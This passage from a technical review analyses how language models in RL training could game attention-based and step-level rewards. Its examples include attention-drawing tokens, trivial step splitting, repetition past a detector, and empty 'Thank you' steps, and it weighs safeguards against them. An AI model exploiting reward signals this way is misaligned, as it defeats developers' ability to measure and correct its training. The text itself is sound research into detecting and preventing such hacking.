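With a score of 4, training favours the word that draws more attention, even though it doesn't improve the response. With a score of −4, the preference reverses because more attention now means a larger share of the penalty. This follows from ABC's formula, but nobody has tested it experimentally. The effect is an example of the gradient bias described earlier, in which PPO ignores how a token changes the rewards of the tokens before it.

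Training can even favour a worse response, as in the "Great film" example. The attention-drawing word gets 0.8 of its response's score, so it gets more credit than the plain word's 1.6 whenever that response scores above 2.

The trick doesn't increase the total reward. In the first two rows, the attention-drawing word takes 1.6 points from the first two tokens, but the response still earns 4. A developer watching only the average reward would see nothing unusual, or would see the average fall.

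Over a long training run, positive scores could push attention towards the end of the response until ABC turned back into the sparse reward. This would remove ABC's benefit but do little further harm. Negative scores could push attention towards the start, leaving later tokens with almost no reward to learn from.

The average scores in all three of Chan's tasks were positive, so the derivation predicts that attention moved towards the end of the responses during training. Chan and colleagues don't report where the attention went. The sign of the average score alone can't explain ABC's poor results in the RED experiments, because ABC did worse than the sparse reward both with a model whose average scores were negative and with one whose scores were positive.

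### What training can change in each design

How easily a language model can influence its own credit depends on where the attention weights come from:

| Source of the weights | Example | How training could change them |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen reward model | ABC | Through the text of the response |
| The language model itself | CompPO, FlowTracer | Through the text, and through the parameters that compute the attention |
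| A pass over fixed data before training | AttentionPO | Not at all |

If the reward model is frozen, the language model can exploit attention-based rewards only by producing words that attract attention. Punctuation is an obvious candidate, because ABC assigned much of the reward to a full stop in SCAR's film example. The language model could learn to produce such words without any understanding of the reward model, since sampling would generate them by chance and PPO would reinforce them.

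When the weights come from the language model itself, an update that changes its words also changes its attention. CompPO treats each gate as a fixed number during an update, so training can't directly adjust the attention to get a better gate. Shi's team warn that the model could still slowly learn attention patterns that manipulate the estimate without improving its answers. They report gate values only for finished models, so their results don't show whether the gates drifted during training. Correct answers had higher gates than incorrect ones, averaging 0.64 against 0.57, so a rise during training could mean that the model was solving more problems.

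The bonuses for highly attended tokens in FlowTracer and in Li and colleagues' anchor method are harder to exploit in this way. They multiply GRPO's advantage, which is negative for below-average responses, so a token that attracts attention is penalized more in a bad response and reinforced more in a good one. FlowTracer also limits its bonus to 40% of tokens, however much attention the others attract.

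The method in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* is more open to exploitation because its reward directly scores the language model's attention and internal vectors. Changing the attention could therefore increase the total reward, which isn't possible under ABC.

Several experiments show that training can change a model's attention considerably:

- In small transformers that learned to find paths through a network, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that attention to the destination rose throughout reinforcement learning. With one algorithm it ended above 95%.
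- *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently increased attention to images in the middle and late layers.
- *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) trained driving agents with three different rewards, and their attention to navigation data differed by a factor of up to 4.7.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave each model the same prompts and responses at every stage of supervised fine-tuning, so that differences in the text could not explain changes in attention. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, attention to the task description fell in most heads. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) changes attention deliberately, using a loss that pulls the model towards the attention patterns of successful responses and away from those of failed ones.

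But training doesn't always change attention much. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's attention to images before and after reinforcement learning and found a median correlation of 0.98. The published maps average over 28 layers, which could hide a change in any one of them. Attention didn't determine the credit in any of these experiments, so they show that a model could exploit an attention-based reward by shifting its attention, but not that it would.

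AttentionPO prevents both exploits, but training can still mainly change the probabilities of the few tokens with very large weights, because that lowers the loss fastest. This could lead to overfitting.

### A model that chooses which steps get credit

The closest experiment on exploiting how credit is divided among steps uses citations instead of attention. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained search agents that summarise their progress and cite the earlier steps that mattered. In a successful attempt, the cited steps get extra credit. To keep an agent from gaining credit by citing every step, the team compared attempts at the same question. A cited step loses its extra credit if failed attempts also cited a similar step, and gets more if only successful attempts did. If several failed attempts and no successful ones cited a similar step, it gets an extra penalty.

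These are the accuracies on 83 test questions that require many searches:

| Training | 32B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Without the penalty for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Without any comparison between attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| With random steps cited | 38.6% | 32.5% |

Without the penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer. Yin's team think it was probably over-optimising for the extra credit. That is plausible, but the ablation doesn't isolate the cause. The penalty also directly discouraged useless searches, so removing it might have caused the same behaviour even in a model that wasn't pursuing extra credit.

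With all the safeguards in place, the agents' citations matched the steps that a stronger model judged relevant better than citing every step would have. For the smaller model, the agent's citations had an F1 score of 69.3, compared with 53.9 for citing every step. Citations are easier to manipulate than attention, because the agent writes them and training acts on them directly.

### Reward hacking with step-level rewards

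Experiments on mathematical reasoning provide more evidence about dense rewards in general. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a process reward model's scores for each reasoning step. When they credited each reasoning step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed at about training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

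In one example, the opening steps only planned the solution and scored well, while the later steps contained errors. The summed credit reinforced the planning and discouraged the attempt to solve the problem, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

Cheng's team then credited each reasoning step with the lowest score from that step onward, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. The model reached an average of 49.3%, and reward hacking didn't appear until training step 270. The model then learned to write things like "Thank you" or nothing, because the process reward model's score for each step didn't depend on whether more steps followed.

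How developers turn step scores into credit can therefore greatly affect hacking. Using the lowest score also changes the total that training maximises, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of how credit is split. ABC avoids the simplest version of the problem because its token rewards always add up to the reward model's score, so adding more highly rated steps can't increase the total unless that score rises.

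Models can also exploit rewards that are divided by the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The models broke simple operations into many trivial steps to raise the average. Another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and models trained with it learned to write the whole solution as one step. These results suggest that models could exploit the length bias of ABC's uniform baseline in practice, although the rewards were different.

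A model can also exploit a reward by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of responses and rewarded it for matching human critiques. In long training runs, the model repeated the same critique, and this reward rose while the reward for the final outcome fell.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured such a gap exactly, on a task where a program could check every step. Training on the exact step rewards raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.871. With one flawed verifier, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The paper concludes that models exploit a verifier's tendency to overrate a behaviour if they can produce that behaviour. By the same reasoning, an error in a reward model's attention matters most if the language model can easily write text that triggers it.

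The exact step rewards worked well, so dense rewards were not in themselves the problem. Rewarding only the final outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps. In programming tasks, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that hacking started slightly later when models earned credit for each test passed than when they had to pass every test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

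### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection against gaming the split is to keep more of the score at the end of the response. In the five-token example with a score of 4, lowering $\beta$ has these effects:

| $\beta$ | Reward-to-go, plain word | Reward-to-go, attention-drawing word | Score above which training still favours the attention-drawing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
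| 0.8 | 2.08 | 3.36 | 2.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 3.60 | 3.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.52 | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| 0.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to $\beta$ but disappears only at zero, and lower settings earned less reward on Chan's film reviews.

Subtracting the average score for the prompt, as GRPO does, has a smaller downside. If both responses score 4 and the average is 4, the preference disappears. It would return for responses that score above average and reverse for those that score below, so the effects would partly cancel.

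The KL penalty is unlikely to help much. Chan's team started with a penalty strength of 0.2, at which raising a word's probability from 50% to nearly 100% lowers the reward by about 0.14 points when the model writes that word. This is far less than the 1.6-point gap in the example. The penalty is more useful against over-optimisation of the score, because the language model may have to move further from the reference model to find responses whose scores are far too high. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also restricts what the model can learn.

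Capping each token's share of the attention would prevent one full stop from taking most of the reward, but many tokens could still do so together. With a cap of 2% in a 100-token response, 40 late tokens could hold 80% of the attention. CompPO's limits on its gates have a similar weakness because the gates multiply. Ten gates of 0.8 in a row let through 11% of the later value, while ten gates of 0.2 let through only a ten-millionth.

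Developers can also limit the score itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference response and applies the sigmoid function to the result, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. This reduces the incentive to seek extreme scores. Under ABC, however, it would make every reward positive, so training would always favour attention-drawing words. Subtracting a further 0.5 would make the reward zero for a response that scores the same as the reference.

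Correcting for attention sinks removes an easy way to exploit the reward. However, a fixed list of sinks, such as punctuation marks, covers only the known ones, and a language model may learn to exploit others during training. The correction by value vectors would be harder to exploit, because attracting attention would no longer be enough to receive credit. It still doesn't account for the earlier layers.

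RED avoids the problem in the example because its credit for the first two tokens doesn't depend on what follows. SCAR's credit for those tokens does depend on what follows, so its measured effects don't guarantee that it avoids the problem.

A second reward model is most useful against errors in the score. If the score keeps rising on the first reward model but falls on the second, the language model is probably exploiting the first. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced hacking, and Chan's team suggest using disagreement between the models to adjust token rewards. But models trained on the same comparisons may share errors. They may also share attention sinks, so averaging their attention wouldn't necessarily stop the language model from gaming how the score is split among tokens.

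Cheng's team had a stronger check because mathematics problems have correct answers. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised average accuracy to 53.3% and prevented the late hacking, but training still collapsed when they used summed credit. In another run, with a different base model and doubled step rewards, training collapsed at step 365, after the answer checker had accepted long, repetitive solutions. Refusing to reward those solutions didn't help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed. Preference training has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent would be new human comparisons of the model's latest responses.

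None of these checks would directly show that a language model was manipulating the attention weights. Shi's team recommend monitoring the gates during training and continuing to evaluate the model's behaviour separately. For ABC, a developer could train one model with attention-based rewards and another with the sparse reward, stop both at the same average score, and compare where the frozen reward model attends in their responses. If attention had moved towards the end only in the ABC model's responses, and moved further at higher values of $\beta$, that would be good evidence that the model had learned to exploit how attention divides the reward.
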